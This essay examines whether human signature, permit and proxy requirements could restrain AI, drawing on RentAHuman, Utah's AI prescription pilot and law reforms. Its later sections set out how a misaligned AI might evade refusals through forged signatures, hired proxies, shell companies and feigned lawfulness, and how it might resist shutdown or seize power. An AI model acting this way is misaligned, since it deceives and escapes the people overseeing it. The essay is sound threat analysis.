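RentAHuman, a website that lets AI agents hire people, opened on 1 February 2026. Becher (2026) describes how it works in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. A developer connects an agent to the site, and the agent searches profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message someone directly or post a task, called a bounty, for people to apply for. The site holds the payment until the worker sends proof, typically a photo, and the agent accepts it. Most listed tasks are physical, such as collecting a package or checking that a shop exists.

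Far more people have signed up than have found work:

| Date | Registered people | Completed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | More than 590,000 | About 5,500, according to a co-founder |
| July 2026 | More than 776,000 | No figure |
| December 2026 | More than 787,000 | No figure |

The July figure comes from JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* and the December one from RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*. In March RentAHuman had fewer than one completed job for every 100 people registered.

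Even the count of completed jobs may be too high. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 bounties publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 37 were marked completed, but 35 of the 37 showed no worker in any of the available places. At least 32.7% of the bounties came through channels built for software, though a person could have been directing that software. The site labelled nearly every poster "human", so workers could not reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them.

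Four of the 303 bounties were in the study's "identity proxy" category, with a median rate of $60 an hour. People seem to have posted these four through the ordinary website. The sample is tiny, but it shows that some customers want to hire a person for their identity. The 303 bounties drew 50,953 applications in total, which suggests that finding someone willing would not be the main difficulty.

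An Iranian lawyer writing in JURIST worries that an agent could split a harmful plan into innocent-looking errands, so that no worker understands what she is helping with. Such a worker would see no reason to object. He also asks who would owe the worker her pay, since the agent has no legal identity. RentAHuman partly addresses this by collecting the payment in advance and holding it in escrow.

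### Five signers

Suppose an action needs human signatures, five people could sign, and each independently refuses with probability 10%. If all five must sign, the chance that at least one refuses and blocks the action is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

If any one signature is enough, all five must refuse to block it, and the chance of that is

0.1^5 = 0.001%.

The same five people are 41,000 times more likely to block the action under the first rule. Most proxy arrangements are closer to the second rule. For example, a British company needs one human director, and if the first candidate refuses, the company can ask another.

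Refusals are often linked, though. An English court can freeze a defendant's assets, and any bank that has notice of the order and knowingly helps to move the money risks punishment for contempt of court. If one bank refuses a transfer for this reason, others will also refuse it once they have notice. Compliance rules can have a similar effect. When a JURIST writer tried to register on RentAHuman from Iran, the site told him that bounties were not available in his country. He writes that Iranians can meet similar blanket refusals when they try to buy an AI subscription or join a chess website, even where no regulation forbids the sale.

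Suppose each signer still refuses 10% of the time, but half of those refusals come from a court order that binds all five. The chance of an order is then 5%. Without an order, each signer refuses independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps the total for each at 10%.

| How the refusals are related | Blocked if all five must sign | Blocked if any one can sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.001% |
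| Half come from a shared court order | 27.5% | 5% |
| All five always decide alike | 10% | 10% |

When signers' refusals are linked, the first rule becomes weaker and the second far stronger. A government that wanted to stop an AI from trying signers until one agrees could therefore achieve more with one enforceable order than by relying on each signer's conscience. But signers who all use the same AI to review documents are also linked, and may all approve the same bad transaction.

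An AI that chose its own proxies would do better than these figures suggest, because it wouldn't pick them at random. It could look for people who needed the money or had never refused before.

### When can a proxy really refuse?

A proxy has to know enough to recognise when there is a reason to refuse. The mortgage signers could have looked up the loans, but someone hired for one errand may not be able to find out what it is for. A proxy also needs time to read carefully, and the Wells Fargo manager's experiment shows that an employer may treat that as a fault.

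Liability gives her a reason to use that time if she expects to be held liable. If a nominee earns $1,000 a year from a company and thinks she has a one in 10,000 chance of a $500,000 judgment, her expected loss is only $50. Insurance would reduce it further. The threat of prison or losing a professional licence is harder to insure against, and probably makes people more careful.

All of this matters much less if the client can replace her in an afternoon.

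| Proxy | What she knows | Time | What she risks | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo signer | Often only her own name on the page | About a minute | A charge of false swearing, which few expected | Any colleague |
| Nominee director of 2,000 companies | What the client tells her | An hour a year per company | Damages and disqualification | Another nominee |
| RentAHuman worker | Her own task | As long as the task takes | Depends on the task | Hundreds of thousands of profiles |
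| German notary in a land sale | The whole contract, which she reads aloud | As long as the reading takes | Damages and her office | Another notary with the same duties |

Of the four, only the notary is clearly a real check, largely because any notary who replaced her should see the same problem. A second nominee might not know why the first one left.

In Britain, an auditor who leaves a listed company must give a statement of the reasons. A copy normally goes to the public company registry, where the next auditor can read it before taking the job. A director who resigns generally has no such duty, so a company run by an AI could go through several nominees without any of them learning why earlier ones had refused to sign.

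## How quickly can the law drop a human requirement?

A person who refuses to sign can stop a project only while a rule requires her signature. Companies, agencies and legislatures have all ended such rules in recent years, taking anywhere from a day to more than four years.

| Route | Case | Time from proposal to effect | What went | Who remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision not to enforce | US Treasury, ownership reports, 2025 | Same day, and 24 days to a formal exemption | Naming a company's owners to the Treasury | The owner whom the company's bank identifies |
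| Emergency order | New York, notarisation by video, 2020 | 12 days after the governor declared an emergency | Meeting the notary in person | The notary |
| Private delegation | Meta, reviews of new features, 2025 | Probably weeks | A staff reviewer for most changes | Staff, for new or complicated cases |
| Agency waiver | Utah, AI prescription renewals, 2026 | About 10 weeks from signature to launch | A doctor's approval of each renewal, in later stages | A doctor, who was still approving every renewal in August |
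| Treaty | Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, 2022 | 22 months | A human driver | Whoever national law requires |
| Statute | UK, automated decisions, 2026 | 15 months from the bill, over four years from the first proposal | The person making the decision | A person who reviews it on request |

These times are only roughly comparable, because officials and managers often work on a change in private before they announce it.

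When private companies delegate decisions to AI, they leave the least public record. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta planned to let AI approve up to 90% of its internal risk assessments, which check new features for problems such as privacy violations. Meta could do this without a vote by any legislature or agency. According to NPR, it had been expanding the system since April. Meta said it would keep human experts for new and complicated issues.

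### Notarising by video

New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, declared a Covid-19 emergency on 7 March 2020. On 19 March he issued an order letting notaries witness signatures by video. The signer had to show photo identification on camera, confirm that she was in New York State and send the notary a copy of the document the same day. Cuomo could act quickly partly because he was copying a tested procedure. Virginia had legalised remote notarisation in 2011, and about twenty other states had followed.

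The order lapsed when the emergency ended in June 2021. New Yorkers then had to meet notaries in person again until a new statute allowed video in early 2022. Most American states now allow remote notarisation permanently. England also allowed witnesses to watch the signing of a will by video from 2020, but the government let that rule expire in January 2024.

These orders saved people a trip to the notary, but the notary still had to check the signer's identity and could still refuse. Covid also made meeting in person dangerous, which gave governors an obvious reason to change the requirement. A government that feared losing a race to build AI might decide that the race was an emergency too, though courts could disagree.

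### The ownership reports that American companies no longer file

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to stop people from hiding behind shell companies. Starting in January 2024, companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The requirement covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

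On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the duty against American citizens or companies. An interim rule on 26 March exempted every domestic company and left the duty on about 20,000 foreign ones, fewer than one in a thousand of the companies originally covered. The requirement had taken three years to introduce and applied to domestic companies for less than fifteen months.

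Congress never repealed the Act. Duane Morris' *U.S. Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of CTA* (2025) pointed out that an announcement could not amend the statute, and Cadwalader's *US Treasury Department Suspends Enforcement of Corporate Transparency Act* warned of a possible court challenge or reversal by a later president. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026, using a clause in the Act that lets it exempt companies if their reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement.

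FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans already filed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). A future government that wanted to restore the register would have to collect the names again.

Banks still check who owns a company, so the exemption does little for an AI that needs a bank account. It does help an AI that only needs to hold property through a company nobody can trace. The bank rule may also change, because Bisanz and colleagues note that FinCEN is legally required to revise it.

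### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah's waiver goes further because it suspends a rule that puts a human expert in charge of a decision. A 2024 law created a state AI office that can temporarily waive regulations for companies testing AI. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. In the signed text, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the division promises not to act against Doctronic for what would otherwise be unlicensed practice. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI prescribing either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

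The doctor's role shrinks in three stages:

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, an article in JAMA Health Forum (2026), puts this stage at the first 250 patients.
2. A doctor reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them, according to Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases.
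3. Doctors check a random sample.

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) describes Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor. This description was premature, because the pilot was still in its first stage a month later.

In the early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which went to a second doctor. At least one doctor supported the AI 97% of the time. Out of 100 requests, the first doctor would therefore have held up six or seven renewals, and neither doctor would have supported the AI in about two cases. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so these figures are only a rough guide to what the doctors' review adds.

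Even in the last stage, a prescription can have a human's name on it. The agreement protects a clinician who serves only as the "named prescriber" and never deals with the patient, so Utah in effect allows a proxy. Patients can still sue Doctronic if the AI harms them.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

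Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, warned that approving one use of AI in healthcare often leads quickly to a much larger one, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Events so far support her. Doctronic's AI may not start a patient on a new drug, but in October Utah allowed another company's AI to start patients on acne drugs. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that two doctors must approve each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, and that later stages again reduce the review to a sample. By then Utah had four such pilots, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). The state AI office's slides, *Healthcare AI*, mention about 40 more proposals and the possibility of licensing an AI much like a doctor, after a "digital residency".

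Either side can end Doctronic's agreement at any time for any reason. It was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state granted its one permitted extension, and it is unconfirmed whether the state did.

### Slower routes in Britain and Vienna

Under the European data protection rules that Britain kept after Brexit, an organisation generally could not let software alone make a decision with serious effects on someone, such as refusing her a loan. Consent was one exception. The British government proposed dropping the restriction in September 2021. It withdrew its first bill in March 2023 and introduced a replacement, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. A new government introduced a third bill that October, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025. DLA Piper's *Commencement of the data protection provisions* (2026) dates the Act's main data protection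 changes to 5 February 2026.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A bank can now let software refuse a loan, but the applicant can ask for a human review. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, remain more restricted, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026).

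The safeguards apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data regulator, uses the same phrase to define automation. If an employee approved hundreds of refusals without reading them, that would probably not count. But the Act lets ministers specify by regulation what does count, so they could loosen the test without a new Act.

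Treaties can also require a human. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. In September 2020 a United Nations working group adopted an amendment that treats this requirement as satisfied while an approved automated system is driving. Countries had 12 months to object after formal notice, and the amendment took effect six months later, on 14 July 2022. The change depends on national law, which may still require a person. Germany, for example, requires a human "technical supervisor" who can switch off a driverless car remotely.

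### Robot zones in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, predicts a much more abrupt change. In its worse ending, the United States and China each create special economic zones where AI systems can build robots and factories without the usual permits, because each government fears that the other will industrialise first. The factories eventually fill the zones and spread beyond them, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone.

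Kokotajlo can also imagine such zones in a good future. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he describes people living much as they do now while robot factories in nearby zones make everything they need.

A zone would suspend many approvals at once, whereas each case in the table changed only one. Political support may also be easier to win, since a government could keep its permit rules everywhere else and tell voters the exemption covered only some empty land.

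Competition would add pressure, because a state that insisted on every permit could lose the factories to its neighbour. States may be starting to compete in a similar way through regulatory sandboxes, programmes that relax rules for companies testing new products. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". Doctronic has since talked to regulators in Arizona, and Hooper, Lundy & Bookman (2026) list Arizona, Delaware and Texas among the other states with sandboxes.

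Real zones have a mixed record. Chinese leaders discussed special export zones in April 1979, and the national legislature approved rules for the first ones, including Shenzhen, in August 1980. These zones relaxed rules on foreign investment and land use, but officials still approved projects. Honduras created zones in 2013 that could write much of their own law. Its Congress repealed the system in 2022, and its Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera, the best-known zone, responded to the repeal by claiming about $10.7 billion from the state, so ending a zone may be expensive for a government.

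### States, doctors, judges and banks

One good reason to expect human requirements to last much longer than *AI 2027* suggests is that so many governments have to agree to drop them. Utah's waiver covers only Utah residents, so a company that wanted to prescribe across the United States would need permission from 49 other states. In 2023, three years after Cuomo's order, California passed a law allowing its own notaries to work remotely, and gave itself until 2030 to put the law fully into effect.

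This protects doctors and notaries better than it protects the permits for a data centre, because a data centre needs only one site. Voters may still object to a data centre, as they did in the November ballot measures. In Argentina, the government retreated from its plan for companies without humans after senators objected.

Governments also constrain each other. The EU allows personal data to flow freely to Britain only while it considers British protection adequate. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* reports that fear of losing the EU's approval stopped the British government from loosening its rules further.

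Professions defend their roles, often with good arguments about safety. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged Utah's medical board to press for physician oversight of AI prescription renewals. The board had already failed to stop the pilot, but doctors elsewhere have had more success. The California Medical Association sponsored a law, in force since January 2025, under which only a doctor or another qualified professional may deny insurance coverage for a treatment as medically unnecessary. Other states have passed laws to keep professional licences with humans (Quarles, *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*).

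Judges have extended some human requirements and blocked others. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. This extended the protection to cases where a lender's employee had formally made the decision. American judges, however, blocked the ownership reports before the Treasury gave up on them.

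Counterparties can keep asking for a human after the law stops requiring one. When states allowed remote notarisation in 2020, Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders, accepted it only under its own conditions, for instance on identity checks and title insurance. A bank or an insurer could insist that a named person approve a data centre's largest payments. This obstacle is fairly weak, because a bank would drop the condition if competitors offered the same loan without it and lost no money.

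### New rules that require a human

Some legislatures are adding human requirements. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying too heavily on its output, override that output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

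High-risk uses include AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply and in critical digital infrastructure, so the rule could apply to some of the systems that run power grids and data centres. The rule requires that a person be able to intervene, but usually doesn't require that person to approve each action.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its human oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on new dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If those dates hold, Europe will have taken more than six and a half years to bring in a human requirement. A separate EU restriction on fully automated decisions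 still applies, though Britain has loosened its own version.

Introducing a requirement can take much longer than suspending one, because somebody has to write standards, train inspectors or build a database first. But a narrow rule can take effect quickly. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, and the ban applied as soon as the governor signed it.

### Single steps or whole systems?

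In the cases so far, governments have mostly removed or weakened single steps. New York changed how people met a notary, Britain moved human involvement from the original decision to the review, and Utah still requires a doctor's approval before Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription. The Treasury abruptly exempted almost every company in the country from one report, but left the bank's identity check in place.

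In at least one clear case, a government has suspended a whole system of approvals. In 2005 Congress let the secretary of homeland security waive any legal requirement that would slow the construction of barriers on the US border. A waiver takes effect when the government publishes it, and opponents can challenge it only on constitutional grounds. On 1 April 2008 the secretary, Michael Chertoff, waived more than 30 laws along about 470 miles of the border, including the main federal laws on environmental review, endangered species and clean water. That June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to an earlier waiver.

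Even with Chertoff's waivers, the government had to acquire the land it didn't own. Much of the land in Texas was private, so government lawyers had to sue the owners, and dozens of those cases were still open nearly ten years later. The owners could delay the project and demand compensation, but they could rarely stop it.

Congress could write a similar clause for AI data centres and the power stations that supply them. The law might take years to pass, as Britain's did, but once in force it could let a single official suspend most of the required approvals in a day.

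## Would these steps restrain an AI that did not obey the law?

An AI that didn't care about the law could go ahead without a permit, whereas Michael Chertoff needed an Act of Congress before he could set aside more than 30 laws at the border. Whether the AI got away with it would depend on who noticed and what they could do about it.

### A data centre without permission to grow

Suppose an AI runs a data centre and wants to double its size. It needs a director's signature on a new power contract, a bank account to pay from and an air permit for more gas turbines, but people have refused to give it any of these.

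An AI that obeys the law stops when it is refused permission. Nobody has to catch it, because it treats the refusal as a reason not to go ahead. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents this way, so that they would refuse to break the law even if their owners told them to. Such an AI could still be misaligned. It could lawfully look for a more willing director, move the project to a state with weaker rules or lobby for a waiver. *Consider granting AIs freedom* expects that some AIs with goals unlike ours would try to persuade people to grant them legal rights.

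A misaligned AI that works under cover of law is willing to break rules but can't afford to be caught. It might forge the director's signature, pay a proxy or open the account through a shell company. The refusals stop it only if somebody checks, for instance if the electricity supplier phones the director. But every false document is also something an auditor could find later. If each forgery independently had a 2% chance of exposing the scheme, 50 of them would give a chance of

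1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

An AI that needed only one forgery would probably get away with it.

An AI that openly defies the law would run the turbines without a permit and carry on after a court told it to stop. Somebody would then have to cut off the gas or enter the building. A bank's refusal is harder to get around, because the bank can block a payment without sending anyone to enforce its decision. The AI would have to steal, pay in crypto-assets or manage without suppliers who want ordinary money.

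| What is missing | AI that keeps to the law | AI that breaks it secretly | AI that defies it openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Waits, or looks for another signer | Goes ahead unless the supplier spots the forgery | Goes ahead unless the supplier stops delivering |
| Bank account | Cannot pay | Pays unless the bank sees through the shell company | Cannot pay through a bank that refuses |
| Permit | Does not build | Builds until an inspector finds out | Builds until police or the gas supplier shut the site down |

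An AI that expected to lose an open conflict would have reason to obey the law, or appear to, until it expected to win. A long record of lawful conduct would therefore be weak evidence of what it would do once it was stronger.

### Who carries out a court order?

Sceptics argue that rules restrain a powerful AI only as long as people can enforce them. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the humans must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the real power, though nobody could say in advance how or when.

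Human ownership of a data centre could also stop giving people control over it. A court order to shut one down works because a sheriff and the utility's engineers carry it out. An AI could become strong enough to defeat those people, or their employers could hand their jobs to AI. Once software controls the switch that disconnects the site, the order cuts the power only if the software carries it out. People could lose control this way without a fight, even with the courts still in place.

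Coups offer some evidence on this, because their leaders also lack the legal authority they need. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. Constitutions therefore don't reliably stop even humans from taking power illegally.

Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that a coup's outcome depends largely on what soldiers expect each other to do. Most don't want to fight their colleagues, so they join the side they think will win. Plotters therefore try to capture the radio station early and announce that they are already in charge.

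In Germany's Kapp Putsch of March 1920, a missing signature did hinder the plotters. Rebel troops occupied Berlin, the government fled and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Many civil servants refused to work for him, and the unions called a general strike. The central bank refused to give him money because no authorised official had signed the request. Kapp reportedly told the troops' commander to take the money by force, but the commander refused, saying he was an officer, not a safe-cracker. The coup collapsed within days.

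The signature mattered because the bank's staff wouldn't pay without it and the soldiers wouldn't rob the bank. That supports the sceptics, since the rule worked only because people followed it. But the rule also gave officials across Berlin a shared reason to refuse, and let them predict that their colleagues would refuse too.

An AI with its own robots would not need those officials or soldiers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could replace the people whose refusals have defeated past coups. They mostly have human leaders in mind, but a misaligned AI would gain the same advantage. One remedy they suggest is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. If AI did the policing, enforcement of the law would depend on how well that training had worked.

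Governments could also avoid running every police robot and power station on copies of one model, because identical copies might all rebel together. Some governments have divided power among human forces in a similar way. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that coups are more likely to fail in countries with armed forces outside the regular army, although creating a new force can itself provoke a coup attempt.

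### Would AIs want the law for themselves?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AIs would have their own reasons to uphold the law. In *Prefer law to values* (2009), he compares living among robots to choosing a new country. An emigrant looks for somewhere she can prosper and be safe from theft and violence, and cares much less about the locals' values. While robots are about as capable as people, both sides can gain from trade. Once robots are far more capable, people become like retirees, who have little work to offer and live on what they own. Hanson argues that people could still do well if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves.

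Katja Grace, a researcher who at first doubted this, explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* how it could work. She describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Two obstacles, neither of which depends on human kindness, discourage the group from robbing a minority. A would-be robber has to persuade most of the group to switch sides at once, and anyone they approach might report them. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, so members of the majority have to worry that they will be the next victims.

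Guive Assadi makes a similar argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He puts Alaska's wealth, apart from federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take all of that wealth. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would feel their property was safe afterwards. On this view, AIs would have reason to leave human property alone even after human labour had become worthless to them.

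Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect each other's property and still take ours, much as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from his hens. The AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted. People couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a trap. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, adds that people value rules partly because they have limited memories, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate, so AIs without those weaknesses would have less reason to value them.

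Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI quickly outgrows everyone else, or if AIs become so good at cooperating that they no longer need property rules. In January 2026, he put the chance of a rapid, software-driven leap in AI ability at only 5–10%, but many forecasters have since shortened their timelines.

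After this exchange, Hanson's argument looks plausible for a world with many different AIs that deal with people every day, but weak for a world with one dominant AI. Grace adds an important condition, that there be no obvious line where the law could stop applying. If everyone can see a clear division between humans and AIs, each AI can expect the others to take its side, and robbing humans sets less of a precedent for robbing AIs.

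In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson advises mixing humans and AIs and minimising the ways institutions formally treat them differently. A rule that only a human can sign, own land or direct a company does the opposite. It gives people a veto now, but it may also give AIs less reason to care whether the legal system survives.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that giving AIs some legal rights would make people safer. They consider misaligned AIs that are strong enough to threaten people but not strong enough to be sure of winning. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the courts and police would back the developer. The AI would want to prevent this, and might conclude that it had to disable people in general.

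Their model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Each cell lists the AIs' payoff first, in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do. Humans face the same choice, so the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AIs with punishment would do little to deter them, because they already expect people to shut them down.

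A right not to be deleted could help by making obedience more bearable. With these payoffs, people could treat obedient AIs well enough to leave them 1,500 and still keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people could keep no more than 2,999, because the AIs would still need at least 1,000 to obey. People would then do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack.

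Contract rights work better in the model because trade creates value. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court can enforce an ordinary sale like this, but an agreement between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, since no court would survive to enforce it. The AIs would also need property rights, so that nobody could take their earnings, and the right to sue people who harmed them.

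Each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading if it expects the other to trade, and by attacking if it expects an attack. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights before they become dangerous would help convince them that people meant to cooperate.

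The result depends on how long both sides expect the trading to last. Salib and Goldstein leave this out of the main model, and are too optimistic in saying that valuing future gains less would generally just mean that more trades were needed. If each trade is worth 3 and has a chance *p* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*p*, which is above 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. If each trade were worth 30, the limit would be 0.6%. Peace therefore needs valuable trades or a very stable relationship.

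People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Even if it were better than people at repairing servers, it might still pay them to do it, because controlling a repair robot would use computing time it could spend finding primes. This works if the AI is short of chips. If it were short of electricity, it would have a reason to take the power that people need to live.

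### Would rights make AIs too powerful?

An AI that can own property can save money and spend it on more chips, weapons or political influence. It might trade peacefully for years and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this danger but reply that without rights such an AI would attack anyway, so the rights at worst delay the conflict. But the delay could be disastrous if people would have won the earlier fight. They also assume that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. If people could have kept the AI under control without giving it rights, the rights might create a new danger.

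Salib and Goldstein's main remedy is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to buy weapons, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose its property. They would also deny AIs any general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, opposes legal personality for AI. Like Chesterman, he fears that it would let developers escape responsibility, and he doubts that taking money from an AI would work like fining a person. He also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Salib and Goldstein partly answer the objection about fines, because an AI that wanted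 money for its goals would mind losing it. But somebody would still have to detect the offence and seize the money.

Even a lasting peace might leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war between AIs and people would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and people only 8%, so people might have to accept a deal that left them with barely more than 8%.

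The proposal would also remove many of the institutional steps that AIs face today. An AI with these rights could sign contracts and own a data centre without going through a company or a proxy. People would give up some of their vetoes in the hope that the AI would then have too much to lose by attacking them.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without an attack or anyone breaking the law. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. A government funded by income tax needs healthy, educated citizens, and it also needs soldiers and officials willing to follow orders. If it could be funded by taxes on AI companies and use AI to do its work, it would have less reason to listen to voters. The companies could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which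 would make them even wealthier.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, applies this to the history of democracy in an interview with Rob Wiblin. He attributes democracy's spread largely to competition between states, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger economies and armies. AI that could do the work and the fighting would remove that advantage.

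People might keep voting and signing permits, but their choices would matter less. For instance, a planning official could still refuse a permit for a data centre, but a government that depended on AI companies for revenue might take away that power or replace her.

Davidson is unconvinced, and points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who lose their wages can still own shares and land, and that governments can tax whatever AIs earn. He expects power to concentrate in a small group of owners and officials, but doubts that this group would also lose control unless its AIs were misaligned. Mowshowitz questions the link between taxes and representation, and thinks ordinary people already have little effective influence.

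Davidson's objection makes the outcome less total, but that is little comfort to people who own almost nothing. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough test of the argument about taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that they tend to be less democratic, though other researchers dispute that oil is the cause. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in where the money comes from. But even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace.

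### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have much more confidence in existing institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI research from the spread of AI through the economy. They expect this spread to be slow because organisations and laws take time to change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. An AI would normally have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone let it run a power station.

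They also doubt that competition rewards companies for giving up control of their AI, and point to self-driving cars, where firms with poor safety records fell behind. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, saying Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise took its cars off the road, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

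Suspending Cruise's permit stopped the company because it obeyed. Cruise had investors and a parent company with a great deal to lose, whereas a misaligned AI might have no such reason to comply. It could also behave well in minor jobs so that people would trust it with a power station. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for AI that companies can test and withdraw than for AI that hides its goals.

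Slow adoption doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues either, because people who do a little less of the work each year could still end up with no influence. But it would give them longer to respond, and Davidson thinks a gradual loss of power would be easier to understand and resist than a sudden takeover. Resistance would also be easier while governments still needed people's taxes and labour.
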